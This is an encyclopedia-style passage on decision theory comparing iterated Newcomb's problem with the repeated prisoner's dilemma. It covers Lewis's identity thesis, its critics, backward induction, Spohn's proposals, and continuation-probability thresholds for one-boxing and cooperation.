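# Iterated Newcomb's problem and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

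## The two problems and the ways of repeating them

Iterated Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among possible acts. In the original problem, a player chooses once between taking one box and taking two. A predictor has already forecast this choice and, based on the forecast, either filled one of the boxes or left it empty. In the iterated version, the same player faces the boxes many times. Philosophers usually discuss it alongside the repeated prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard model of two parties who would both gain by cooperating but each have a reason not to. How the predictor makes each new forecast matters because it determines whether a choice in one round can change what the player finds in a later one.

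### Newcomb's problem and its two answers

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An open box holds $1,000, which the player can see. A closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. If it forecast one-boxing, it put the million in the closed box; otherwise it left the box empty. The player knows all of this except what the predictor forecast.

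The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the predictor is right with probability q, whichever act the player chooses. A one-boxer then finds the million with probability q. A two-boxer finds it only if the predictor has made a mistake, and collects the visible $1,000 in any case. The expected sums are:

- one-boxing: q × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

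One-boxing and two-boxing have equal expected payoffs when the predictor's accuracy, q, is 0.5005. Above that, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

The argument for two-boxing does not depend on q. When the player chooses, the closed box already contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. If it contains the million, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it pays more whatever the state of the world.

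Dominance reasoning is unreliable when the act influences the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who does not study because he reasons that the effort will be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. The player in Newcomb's problem has no comparable influence, since the forecast was made before she chose, and defenders of two-boxing conclude that the dominance argument is sound in her case.

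The two arguments reflect two general theories. According to evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome if one learned it had been done. An evidential theorist therefore asks how likely a full box is given that she one-boxes, which is the calculation with q. According to causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. A causal theorist therefore gives the full box the same probability p for both acts. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so she takes both boxes even if the predictor never errs.

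One-boxers object that they tend to win $1,000,000, while causal theorists tend to win $1,000. The usual reply, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the set-up rewards irrationality, since a one-boxer who wins $1,000,000 would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The dispute is far from settled. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% chose two boxes and 31% chose one.

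### The prisoner's dilemma as two Newcomb problems

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the payoffs as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, made the stronger claim that the two are one problem, and that a prisoner's dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner.

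To show this, Lewis replaces the usual prison sentences with money. Each prisoner may take a transparent box holding $1,000. A prisoner who leaves it gets nothing for doing so, but her partner receives $1,000,000. Leaving the box counts as cooperating and taking it as defecting.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A $1,000,000; B $1,000,000 | A $0; B $1,001,000 |
| **A defects** | A $1,001,000; B $0 | A $1,000; B $1,000 |

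A can take a thousand. She also gets a million if and only if B leaves B's thousand, and nothing A does now affects whether she gets the million. The player in Newcomb's problem is in the same position, except that her million depends on a forecast that she will leave her own thousand.

Lewis closes this gap by removing what he considers inessential from Newcomb's problem. The forecast need not come before the choice, provided the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even needs to make a forecast, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could support one. One such process is simulation, which means building a replica of the player, putting it in the same predicament and seeing what it does. The most readily available replica of a prisoner is her partner, who is in the same predicament.

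Most partners are poor replicas, but Lewis calculates that even a poor replica can be enough to make cooperating the better choice for an evidential theorist. He allows the accuracy to differ between the two acts. Let c be the probability that B cooperates if A does, and d the probability that B defects if A does. The expected value of cooperating is then c × $1,000,000, and that of defecting is (1 − d) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Cooperating is better when the average of c and d exceeds 0.5005. For example, if B would cooperate nine times in ten when A cooperates and eight times in ten when A defects, then c is 0.9 and d is 0.2. The average is only 0.55, but cooperating is still worth $900,000 and defecting $801,000.

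Lewis favored defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, on causal grounds. He connected the two to answer people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to learn from, pointing out that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

### Objections to the identity

Jordan Howard Sobel replied in 1985 that only some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems. A prisoner may be nearly certain that her partner will do as she does, even though her own choice is no evidence of her partner's. Suppose A is 99% sure that she will defect and, on quite separate evidence, 99% sure that B will. She should then be about 98% sure that they will match. But if she were to cooperate, she would learn nothing about B, and the chance that B cooperates would stay at 1%. In Lewis's terms, c is 0.01, d is 0.99 and the average is 0.5, just under the threshold.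 Evidential and causal theorists both defect in this case, so it does not raise Newcomb's puzzle.

Not every Newcomb problem is a prisoner's dilemma, either. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argued that a Newcomb problem is a prisoner's dilemma only if chooser and predictor both prefer correctly forecast one-boxing to correctly forecast two-boxing. A predictor who only wants to be right is equally content with either correct forecast, and so does not have a prisoner's payoffs.

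José Luis Bermúdez made a more radical objection in 2013. He argued that A faces a Newcomb problem only if she is highly confident that B is similar enough to serve as a simulation of her. But then she cannot take seriously the two cells of the table in which they choose differently, and a player who takes only two outcomes seriously is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. In later papers he added that the prisoner's dilemma is a strategic problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what another chooser does, while Newcomb's player faces only a fixed environment. He holds that the predictor does not really choose and has no preferences over the outcomes.

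Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, defends Lewis against Sobel and Bermúdez. He accepts Sobel's 1985 examples but denies that they count against Lewis, who tied the predictor's reliability to similarity in the prisoners' reasoning, not merely to confidence that they will choose alike. Against Bermúdez, he argues that Lewis needs only *some* process that could support a forecast, however weak, that B's choice is such a process, and that the argument does not depend on high confidence that B is like A. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also rejects Bermúdez's argument as unsound.

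Badici seems right on this point. The figure of 0.5005 leaves all four outcomes in the table possible, and even near-certainty would not obviously rule out two of them. A prisoner can be sure that an outcome will not occur and still use it to work out what she would have received had she acted otherwise. Part of the disagreement with Sobel, though, is about what counts as a Newcomb problem. Badici concedes that many prisoner's dilemmas do not qualify if the two theories must, by definition, conflict in a Newcomb problem. He gives a version in which a one-boxer gets $1,100 or nothing and a two-boxer gets $2,100 or $1,000, where the theories conflict only if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.9545. Lewis was willing to count cases without conflict as Newcomb problems too.

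Badici's answer on strategic choice is weaker when the problems are repeated. He says that the predictor prefers to make true forecasts. That may make it a player of some kind, but Sobel's 1991 condition excludes exactly this kind of predictor. This hardly matters in a single round, because Lewis's two Newcomb problems have a prisoner in each role and no separate predictor. It matters over many rounds, because a prisoner whose partner defects loses money and may defect in return. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, observes that it is not even clear what would count as benefiting the predictor, and concludes that a repeated Newcomb problem would not resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma. By contrast, Roy Sorensen held in 1985 that the two iterated problems can be treated in much the same way, and Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated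 Prisoners' Dilemmas*, relied on Lewis's identity to apply results about repeated games to Newcomb's problem.

### Four ways to repeat the problem

Nozick's story already involves some repetition, because the player knows that the predictor has often forecast her choices correctly. Leslie (1991) imagines twenty thousand earlier plays, in many of which the player decided at the last moment and as randomly as he could. The predictor was right every time, but Leslie remarks that the grounds for opening both boxes could seem as strong as ever. In these stories, the earlier rounds are only evidence that the predictor is good. Once the player expects further rounds, the predictor's method also matters, and it could work in at least four ways.

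The predictor might forecast all n rounds before the first one and fill each closed box, or leave it empty, accordingly. No choice can then affect what any box contains. For a causal theorist, the closed boxes hold a fixed total, and she receives that total plus $1,000 for each round in which she takes both boxes. Two-boxing in every round therefore beats every other plan, and over a hundred rounds it earns $100,000 more than one-boxing in every round, however many of the closed boxes are full.

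An evidential theorist does not change her mind either. If the predictor has accuracy q in every round and for every plan, then a plan to one-box in k rounds and two-box in the rest has an expected total of

k × q × $1,000,000 + (n − k) × [(1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000].

Switching one round from two-boxing to one-boxing changes this total by 2q × $1,000,000 − $1,001,000, which is positive exactly when q exceeds 0.5005. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of rounds or on the player's experience, though her estimate of q may change as each opened box shows her whether the forecast was right. The result holds only if early boxes don't reveal the contents of later ones. If the player knew that the predictor had made a single forecast for the whole series, she would learn what was in every closed box by opening the first. Her later choices would then give her no further evidence about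 the money, so even an evidential theorist would take both boxes from round two on.

A record-based predictor instead forecasts the player's next choice from her past choices, so each choice she makes affects later forecasts. She still cannot affect the box in front of her, but she can affect later ones. The dominance argument therefore holds within a round but not for the series as a whole, and a causal theorist who ignored this would be making the student's mistake about the exam. The player has to weigh the $1,000 she gives up now against better chances of a million later, which requires some idea of how many rounds remain. Leslie's predictor cannot be working in this way, because a record is little help in forecasting choices that a player makes at random.

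The predictor might instead examine the player's character afresh before each round, by a brain scan or a long interview. A choice can then affect a later box only by changing the player, as when one-boxing becomes a habit. Grudging one-boxing for show might convince a predictor that relies on her record, but it would not convince this one. A sincere change of heart overnight would affect only this predictor's forecast, because the examination would detect it before it had influenced any choice.

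Many causal theorists accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast, even though they consider one-boxing itself irrational. In a single round that advice usually comes too late, but in a series the player can still prepare for the next forecast until the last one has been made. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, formally models the underlying idea for a single decision and leaves repeated ones to future research. In his model the act has no effect on the forecast, but the player's decision theory may. He asks which theory would earn more on average if a policy-maker could instil it in a whole population. If the predictor is accurate enough for evidential theorists to one-box, causal theory does better only if instilling it instead of evidential theory raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast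 by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 with Newcomb's sums. The increase would be larger than that for a predictor with any real insight into how players think.

Finally, the reasoning predictor ignores the player's record and character and works out what a rational player would do. As long as it keeps assuming that she is rational, her current choice cannot affect a later box. If two-boxing is the rational choice, the closed box will be empty in every round, and a player who one-boxes to influence later predictions will get nothing. She could affect later boxes only by surprising the predictor so much that it dropped the assumption, and it would then be forecasting from her record.

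## A known number of rounds and backward induction

If the players know how many rounds there will be, they know that their choices in the last round cannot affect a later one. Backward induction therefore starts by settling the last choice, then works back round by round to the first. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this reasoning leads two players who could each have earned millions to earn a few thousand dollars instead. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts.

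### The induction in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose A and B play Lewis's version of the dilemma ten times. Each wants the largest possible total for herself. Both know the payoffs and the number of rounds, and each knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

In round ten, neither player's choice can be rewarded or punished later. Taking the transparent box adds $1,000 whatever the other does, so both defect. In round nine, cooperating could benefit A only by encouraging B to cooperate in round ten. A has already worked out that B will defect in round ten regardless, so cooperating would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. B reasons in the same way, and both defect. The same argument then applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Each player ends up with $10,000, although each would have had $10,000,000 if both had cooperated throughout.

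The argument also works for a thousand rounds, provided the players know the number. Spohn (2000), in *A Rationalization of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls players who end up like this "terribly silly" and considers it a scandal that no theory of rationality fully explains why they should cooperate. Yet he accepts that the induction is valid under standard assumptions.

If the payoffs in each round measured everything a player cared about, she would not need backward induction to conclude that she should defect. Schwarz made this point in *Iterated prisoner dilemmas* (2018), using a game of 100 rounds. Each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $5 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and a lone cooperator nothing. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Cooperating for 99 rounds and then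 defecting earns $1,005, while defecting throughout earns $510, so a player who wants the most money should cooperate with such a partner until the last round. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are utilities, which measure how much a player wants each outcome, all things considered. Defecting is then better whatever she believes about her partner or about later rounds. The rounds of the money game are therefore not true dilemmas, and Schwarz sees nothing interesting in repeating a true one.

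He is right. In a money game, defecting dominates only with respect to the current round's money. To show that a player should defect, one must also show that defecting now will not lose her more money in later rounds than it gains her now. Backward induction is meant to show this, and whether it succeeds depends on what determines the other party's later moves.

### Ten rounds of Newcomb's problem

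Suppose a causal theorist knows she will face Newcomb's boxes exactly ten times, with a reasoning predictor that takes two-boxing to be rational. In round ten she cannot influence the closed box, so she takes both. The predictor has foreseen this and left the closed box empty. Her choice in round nine cannot change that, so she takes both boxes then too, and likewise in every earlier round. All ten closed boxes are empty and she collects $10,000. The induction is correct here but hardly necessary, because none of her choices affects a later box and she could have settled each round on its own.

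Now suppose that the predictor fills the first closed box and afterwards always forecasts that the causal theorist will repeat her choice from the previous round. She knows this rule. In round ten she again takes both boxes, since no forecast will follow. In round nine, one-boxing costs her $1,000 but puts $1,000,000 in the closed box for round ten, so she one-boxes. The same trade-off applies in every earlier round. Therefore, by backward induction, she one-boxes nine times and then two-boxes.

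| Plan for ten rounds | Reasoning predictor, every closed box empty | Predictor that copies the last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two-box every time | $10,000 | $1,010,000 |
| One-box every time | $0 | $10,000,000 |
| One-box nine times, then two-box | $1,000 | $10,001,000 |

Backward induction doesn't rule out one-boxing before the last round in the second case, because the tenth box depends on what the player did in round nine, not on what it would be rational for her to do in round ten. Giving up $1,000 now is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance that the next box is full by more than 0.001, so even a crude predictor that relies on her past choices gives a causal theorist reason to one-box until the last round.

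The best plan depends on the predictor's rule. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box whenever the player has one-boxed in at least half of the earlier rounds. She can one-box five times and then two-box five times, find every closed box full, and leave with $10,005,000.

A predictor that fills the first box and then copies the player's last choice is in effect playing tit-for-tat. In Lewis's dilemma, a partner who was certain to play tit-for-tat for ten rounds would bring A the sums in the table's last column. But a rational partner wouldn't do so. B can also gain $1,000 by defecting in round ten, and A knows it, so she has no reason to cooperate in round nine. The predictor has no $1,000 of its own to take, so it loses nothing by following its rule to the end. Anyone who applies the result of the repeated prisoner's dilemma to Newcomb's problem is therefore assuming a predictor that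 reasons about the last round as a prisoner would.

### Rejecting the first step

An evidential theorist may not accept the first step of the induction. If in round ten she still puts the predictor's accuracy above 0.5005, whichever act she chooses, one-boxing is better news than two-boxing, just as in a single round. She then one-boxes in the last round, so the induction cannot start, and she one-boxes all ten times. In the prisoner's dilemma, she cooperates in round ten if she thinks her partner is sufficiently likely to choose as she does. Spohn says that evidential theory would deprive backward induction of its basis. He rejects this way of blocking the induction because he thinks the theory either ignores causal relations, gets them wrong, or gets them right and recommends two-boxing after all.

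However, the evidential theorist sometimes accepts the first step. If she knows that the predictor copies her last choice, and she one-boxed in round nine, she knows that the tenth box is full. Two-boxing is then no longer evidence that the box is empty, so she takes both boxes and earns $10,001,000 over the ten rounds, like the causal theorist. If she knows that a reasoning predictor takes two-boxing to be rational, she knows that the box is empty and takes the $1,000. She disagrees with the causal theorist about round ten only if her choice is evidence about the box beyond what she already knows.

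Davis (1977), in *Prisoners, Paradox, and Rationality*, offered a reason to expect such evidence in the prisoner's dilemma. He argued that two rational agents with the same evidence and preferences will make the same choice, unless they choose at random. Two prisoners who believe this is true of them can rule out the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. With Lewis's payoffs, that leaves $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each, so cooperating is the obvious choice even in a single round.

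Sorensen (1985) called this claim the mirror principle in *The Iterated Versions of Newcomb's Problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Spohn quotes his wording. When the number of rounds is known, Davis's argument would apply to the last round as much as to any other, so the backward induction could not begin.

Spohn accepts the mirror principle but considers it incomplete. It implies that the prisoners will choose alike, but not what they will choose. If standard game theory describes how rational agents get from evidence and preferences to a choice, both will defect, and each will expect the other to. Davis derives cooperation only by treating one prisoner's choice as if it determined the other's. Spohn regards this as evidential decision theory again, since the two choices are causally independent.

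This criticism seems fair, and the reasoning predictor illustrates it. That predictor correctly forecasts a rational player's choice whether rationality requires taking one box or two, so a player who knows only that the forecast is correct cannot infer which choice was forecast.

### Doubts about the induction itself

Other critics accept that a rational player defects in the last round but question the steps that follow. Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, doubt the argument because it requires players to keep trusting each other's rationality even after a cooperative move that, by the argument's own conclusion, no rational player would make. Aumann (1995) defended the argument with a proof. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, notes that the proof assumes a mutual belief in rationality that would survive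 any such move, and that Aumann granted that this condition is "rarely met in practice".

Relaxing the condition even slightly can change the result. Suppose two rounds of Lewis's dilemma remain, and A thinks that B will play tit-for-tat with probability r and will otherwise defect both times. If A cooperates now, she gives up $1,000 and has a chance r of gaining $1,000,000 in the last round, so she should cooperate if r exceeds 0.001. Kreps and colleagues developed a precise theory of cooperation along these lines in 1982.

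Spohn finds this line of thought realistic but unsatisfying. If cooperation is rational for ordinary, well-informed people, he argues, it should be all the more rational for perfectly rational players who have no doubts about each other. A defender of backward induction need not accept this requirement on a theory of rationality. Perfect players might be worse off in some situations because they can predict each other so well. Spohn proposed changing the theory to meet the requirement.

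### Spohn's revision of utilities

Spohn's proposal in 2000 grew out of the more general question of how a person should plan for a time when she will think differently. In his example, a guest must choose between driving to a dinner in the country and taking a taxi. The guest knows that after plenty of wine he will think it safe to drive home, and that this judgment will be worse than his present one. He should therefore rely on his present judgment and take a taxi both ways. If he expected to learn something relevant during the evening, he should instead rely on his later judgment. Spohn concludes that planning requires ranking one's possible states of mind as superior or inferior, and that one should evaluate later choices from the superior one.

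He works out the application to repeated games using the prisoner's dilemma and adds that it should carry over to Newcomb's problem with the necessary changes. Roughly, in a series of ten Newcomb rounds, the player would believe before the first round that her choice in round five and the forecast for that round are likely to match. Say she puts the chance of a full box at 0.9 if she one-boxes in that round and at 0.1 if she two-boxes. She then values one-boxing in round five at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. But she is a causal theorist, so when round five arrives she will regard the forecast as independent of her choice. She will give the full box a single probability, say 0.5, and value one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. Before the first round, she can already foresee that she will take both boxes in round five and that, by her present standards, this will be the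 worse choice.

Spohn calls this predicament a trap. Once the player recognizes it, she ranks her expected state of mind in round five as inferior, just as the guest does with his drunken state. In the superior state, both acts have the values she gives them now. To reach it, she must add the equivalent of $400,000 to the value of one-boxing in round five and subtract the same amount from the value of two-boxing.

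The revised values are still hypothetical, and a player who merely wished she had them would still two-box. So Spohn adds what he calls a law of rational utility change, under which insight into the trap should by itself lead a rational player to adopt the revised values. She will then prefer to one-box in round five. A predictor that understands rational players will foresee this and fill the box, which confirms her initial belief. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player expects the other to make the same revision, and how strong a correlation they assume depends on both players' past moves.

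The change has to be in utilities because a change in beliefs would not be enough to stop the backward induction. Beliefs alone could change a player's choice in a later round only by changing what she expects in the rounds after it. No rounds follow the last one, so her choice there would be the same whatever she believed, and the induction could start from that choice. Revised utilities apply in the last round too, so the induction has no fixed choice to start from.

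The difficulty is the belief the argument starts from. The player sees a trap only because she already expects her later choices to match the forecasts. In a series with a reasoning predictor, one-boxing is correlated with full boxes only if rational players revise their utilities, which they do because they see the trap. A player who never had the belief has no trap to escape, so she revises nothing, takes both boxes ten times and is no less consistent. Spohn openly calls his reasoning "bootstrapping" and mostly claims only that cooperation is rationally possible. But he also says that rational players should start by believing in a strong correlation, because experience will then confirm it. Experience will, however, equally confirm the expectations of a player who starts out expecting empty boxes.

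The comparison with the dinner guest is also doubtful. Wine impairs the guest's judgment, but nothing has impaired the player's in round five. She thinks that she cannot influence the box in front of her, and she is right. After opening four boxes, she may even know more than before, and Spohn considers a better-informed state of mind superior to a less informed one. His remedy is to change the player's desires. Yet he acknowledges that the trap in Newcomb's problem lies in how she forms her beliefs, whereas his other examples of traps, such as overeating out of frustration, involve misguided desires.

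Spohn objects that an authority who secured cooperation by punishing defectors would avoid the prisoner's dilemma without solving it, because the punishment would change the players' utilities. His own proposal changes them too, although the players make the change themselves. Once a player has made the revision, she prefers one-boxing, and the later rounds of a prisoner's dilemma are no longer true dilemmas in Schwarz's sense. Spohn would reply that rationality itself requires this change, but he assumes the law that requires it rather than deriving it from anything his opponents accept.

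Spohn gives a longer version of the argument in *Strategic Rationality* (1999), where he expects critics to find such changes as "miraculous" as resolute choice, the policy of carrying out an earlier plan without reconsidering it. He answers that the law concerns only how a person evaluates an act, and that someone who judges that they ought to value something differently already values it differently. Their motivation may lag behind, as it often does in addiction, but he thinks it would follow easily in Newcomb's problem. It might not follow in round ten, when the player can see $1,000 in the open box and knows that leaving it there will not change what is in the other.

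Spohn soon withdrew the proposal, in a footnote to his 2003 paper, because he no longer saw a reasonable way to work it out. He had decided that the single round needed rethinking instead.

Spohn's new argument, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), keeps causal theory but argues that the player's state of mind, meaning the beliefs, desires and intention that produce her act, can be a common cause of the forecast and the act. A player already committed to one-boxing when the predictor makes its forecast gets a full box because of that commitment, and then acts on it. If this makes one-boxing rational in a single round, it does so in the last round of a series as well, and backward induction cannot start. Spohn himself identifies a weakness in the account, which is that the player must have been committed all along, perhaps before she had ever heard of the boxes. The account also needs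 a predictor that responds to her commitment. If the predictor only copies her last choice, her best commitment is still to one-box nine times and then take both boxes.

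## An open future and the causal case for one box

A causal theorist who faces exactly ten rounds with a predictor that copies her previous choice one-boxes nine times and then takes both boxes, because she knows that no prediction will follow her tenth choice. With an open horizon, she never knows that a round is the last. After each round, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability, and she has to choose before she learns whether it will.

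### What a full box next time is worth

As before, the first closed box is full, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in the current round. One-boxing, however, fills the next closed box, and she will get to open that box with probability δ. One-boxing is therefore the better choice when

δ × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

which means when δ exceeds 0.001. Each choice affects only the next box, so she makes the same comparison in every round and one-boxes every time. She does so even if the current round is very probably the last. When δ is 0.002, for example, 998 series in 1,000 end after the first round, and one-boxing is still worth twice what it costs.

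If δ is 0.9, the series lasts ten rounds on average. The expected total is $10,000,000 for one-boxing throughout and $1,010,000 for two-boxing throughout, the same as in a series of exactly ten rounds. But she can no longer pick up an extra $1,000 at the end, because she does not know which round is last.

The threshold, which is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, assumes that her choice completely determines the next forecast. If one-boxing raises the chance of a full box next time by only two percentage points, δ has to exceed 0.05. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that it makes little mathematical difference whether δ is the probability that the series will continue or a discount on later payoffs.

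### Mackie's seer

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, describes how a player's choice could bring about later forecasts. He calls the predictor the seer and cuts the large prize to $10,000, which raises the threshold for δ to 0.1.

In one of the explanations he considers for the seer's success, the game is repeated. The seer thinks choices flow from character, so he treats a player's choice in one round as a sign of what she will do in the next. A player who knows this can one-box so that the seer concludes she is the kind of person who takes only the closed box, and fills it next time. This works even if his theory of character is false and she is one-boxing purely to influence him, as long as he keeps reading her choices this way.

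Mackie considers one-boxing clearly reasonable here. He says the same if a seer removes the money through a hidden trapdoor when the player reaches for both boxes, or if causes can work backwards in time. In each case taking both boxes causes the loss of a large prize, so causal and evidential theorists both recommend one-boxing.

He also imagines a seer whom the player can fool. Her best policy would then be to look like a one-boxer until the seer has made his forecast, then take both boxes. In a repeated game she would have to seem reformed at the start of every round, despite having taken both boxes in the earlier ones. If the seer believed her each time, she would collect $11,000 a round, $1,000 more than a sincere one-boxer. The causal case for one-boxing therefore depends on a seer who treats her past two-boxing as evidence that she will do it again.

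### The same threshold in the prisoner's dilemma

A partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can hold past choices against a player too. Suppose A and B play the version with the transparent boxes, and each follows a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect in every later round. If A always cooperates, her expected total is $1,000,000 / (1 − δ). If she defects at once, she gets $1,001,000 now and $1,000 in each round after that, an expected total of

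$1,001,000 + δ × $1,000 / (1 − δ).

The two totals are equal when δ is 0.001, and above that she should cooperate. The threshold is the same as in Newcomb's problem because the payments are the same. A player who always takes both boxes against the copying predictor also gets $1,001,000 once and $1,000 a round from then on.

The figure is so low only because the game uses Newcomb's payoffs. In Schwarz's money game, where defecting on a cooperator pays $15 instead of $10, δ would have to exceed 0.5.

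Grim trigger is harsh, but carrying out the threat is in the punisher's own interest. Once either player has defected, each expects the other to defect forever, so each does best by defecting too. The same is not true of tit-for-tat. If A defects once by mistake, B copies her in the next round while A copies B's earlier cooperation, and they keep taking turns defecting. B averages roughly $500,000 a round, although she could have had $1,000,000 a round by overlooking the mistake.

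Permanent punishment is one of many arrangements that can last. Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other. By the folk theorem, the repeated dilemma has many equilibria when the players care enough about later rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for any fraction of the rounds, from none to all, there is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate in that fraction. Permanent defection is an equilibrium whatever the value of δ, since cooperating with a partner who will defect regardless costs $1,000 and gains nothing.

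An open horizon therefore makes cooperation possible for rational players, but something else has to lead them to it. Tit-for-tat's two wins in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s, which people sometimes cite, depended on the other entrants. If the other programs had all ignored past moves, the best entry would have been one that always defected.

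A better argument for starting with cooperation is that it costs little. Suppose δ is 0.9, and A thinks that B will either follow grim trigger or always defect. If A cooperates in the first round and B always defects, A loses $1,000. If she defects and B is following grim trigger, she loses almost $9,000,000 in expectation. She should cooperate as long as the chance of grim trigger is above about one in 9,000. With Schwarz's payoffs, the chance would have to be above one in nine. The argument fails for a player who is certain that her partner will always defect, and the folk theorem gives no reason to call such certainty irrational.

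The difficulty disappears if a player knows what rule the other side follows. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play the repeated dilemma against robots they knew were following grim trigger, and varied δ. Such a player only has to work out whether δ is above the critical level. A causal theorist who knows that the predictor copies her last choice is in the same position, so her case for one-boxing is stronger than a prisoner's case for cooperating.

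### Schmidt-Petri's diagnosis

In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri uses the theory of repeated games to explain why people disagree about Newcomb's problem. He starts from Lewis's claim that the problem is a prisoner's dilemma in which one-boxing corresponds to cooperating. According to game theory, causal theorists are then right to take both boxes if the player faces the problem once, and one-boxers are right if she faces it an indefinite number of times. Nozick's story leaves open which case the player is in, so both answers can seem plausible, depending on how one pictures the situation.

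He also explains the predictor's accuracy without appealing to supernatural powers. The two players in a prisoner's dilemma face the same payoffs, so if both want to maximize them, both will defect in a single game and both will cooperate in an indefinite series. In Newcomb's terms, the forecast will match the choice in either case.

The diagnosis may well be true of some people who feel drawn to one-boxing. Few choices in daily life are the last of their kind, and a reader could easily bring that expectation to the boxes. But the evidential argument for one-boxing doesn't depend on later rounds, and evidential theorists stand by it when the player will choose only once. A causal theorist needs future rounds to have a reason to one-box, and Nozick's story includes only the predictor's past successes. She would take both boxes in the final round, even after a thousand earlier ones.

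The explanation of the predictor's accuracy is less convincing. In a single round, it implies that the predictor leaves every closed box empty, because every rational player takes both boxes. But Nozick's predictor is also right about the people who take one box, and they leave with $1,000,000. Knowing the players' incentives would not help it identify those who ignore them.

Over many rounds, equal payoffs do not even guarantee matching choices. Suppose A cooperates while B defects, they swap roles each round, and each will defect for ever if the other breaks the pattern. Each averages roughly $500,000 a round, and neither has a reason to stop if δ is above 0.001. This is also an equilibrium, although their choices differ in every round. To get matching choices, Schmidt-Petri has to assume that the players settle on mutual cooperation or mutual defection, which the symmetry of the payoffs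 does not establish.

The analogy also requires the predictor to have a prisoner's payoffs, gaining a little by leaving the closed box empty and a great deal whenever the player one-boxes. Nozick gives his predictor no such interests, so the predictor does not meet Sobel's condition.

Still, the advice to one-box in an indefinite series does not depend on the analogy. Suppose a predictor aims only to be accurate, and forecasts one-boxing until the player first takes both boxes, then two-boxing ever after. If δ exceeds 0.001, her best reply is to one-box throughout. The predictor is then always right, so it has no reason to change its rule, and unlike a prisoner it does not give up $1,000 a round by keeping to it. However, a predictor that forecasts two-boxing in every round is equally accurate if the player always takes both boxes. The problem of choosing among equilibria therefore remains,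 unless she knows which rule the predictor follows.

### Common causes and joint action

More rounds do not always give a causal theorist a reason to one-box. Suppose a fixed trait inclines some people to one-box, and the predictor detects the trait directly. The trait is then a common cause of the choices and the forecasts. A player with the trait will find many full boxes, but her choices don't cause them to be full, so even a high δ gives her no reason to forgo the $1,000.

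A player could get some evidence about whether the predictor relies on her record by changing her behavior without warning. If she one-boxes twenty times and then takes both boxes, a predictor that copies her last choice will have wrongly filled the closed box, while one that detected what was about to make her switch will have left it empty. A predictor that is right even when players change course must rely on something better than their last choice. The more accurate it is in those rounds, the less reason she has to think that it needs her record, and the weaker the causal case for one-boxing.

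In *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, Hurley (1991) explains the appeal of one-boxing differently from Schmidt-Petri. She argues that cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is attractive because the two players together have the power to bring about an outcome they could agree on, not because a player treats her own choice as evidence about her partner's. People naturally but wrongly assume that they share a similar power with Newcomb's predictor. Her account has an advantage over Schmidt-Petri's because it could explain why one-boxing appeals even to someone who knows there will be only one round. Against a record-based predictor, though, a player needs no joint power, because she can get the next box filled on her own.

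### Does a known upper limit bring back the induction?

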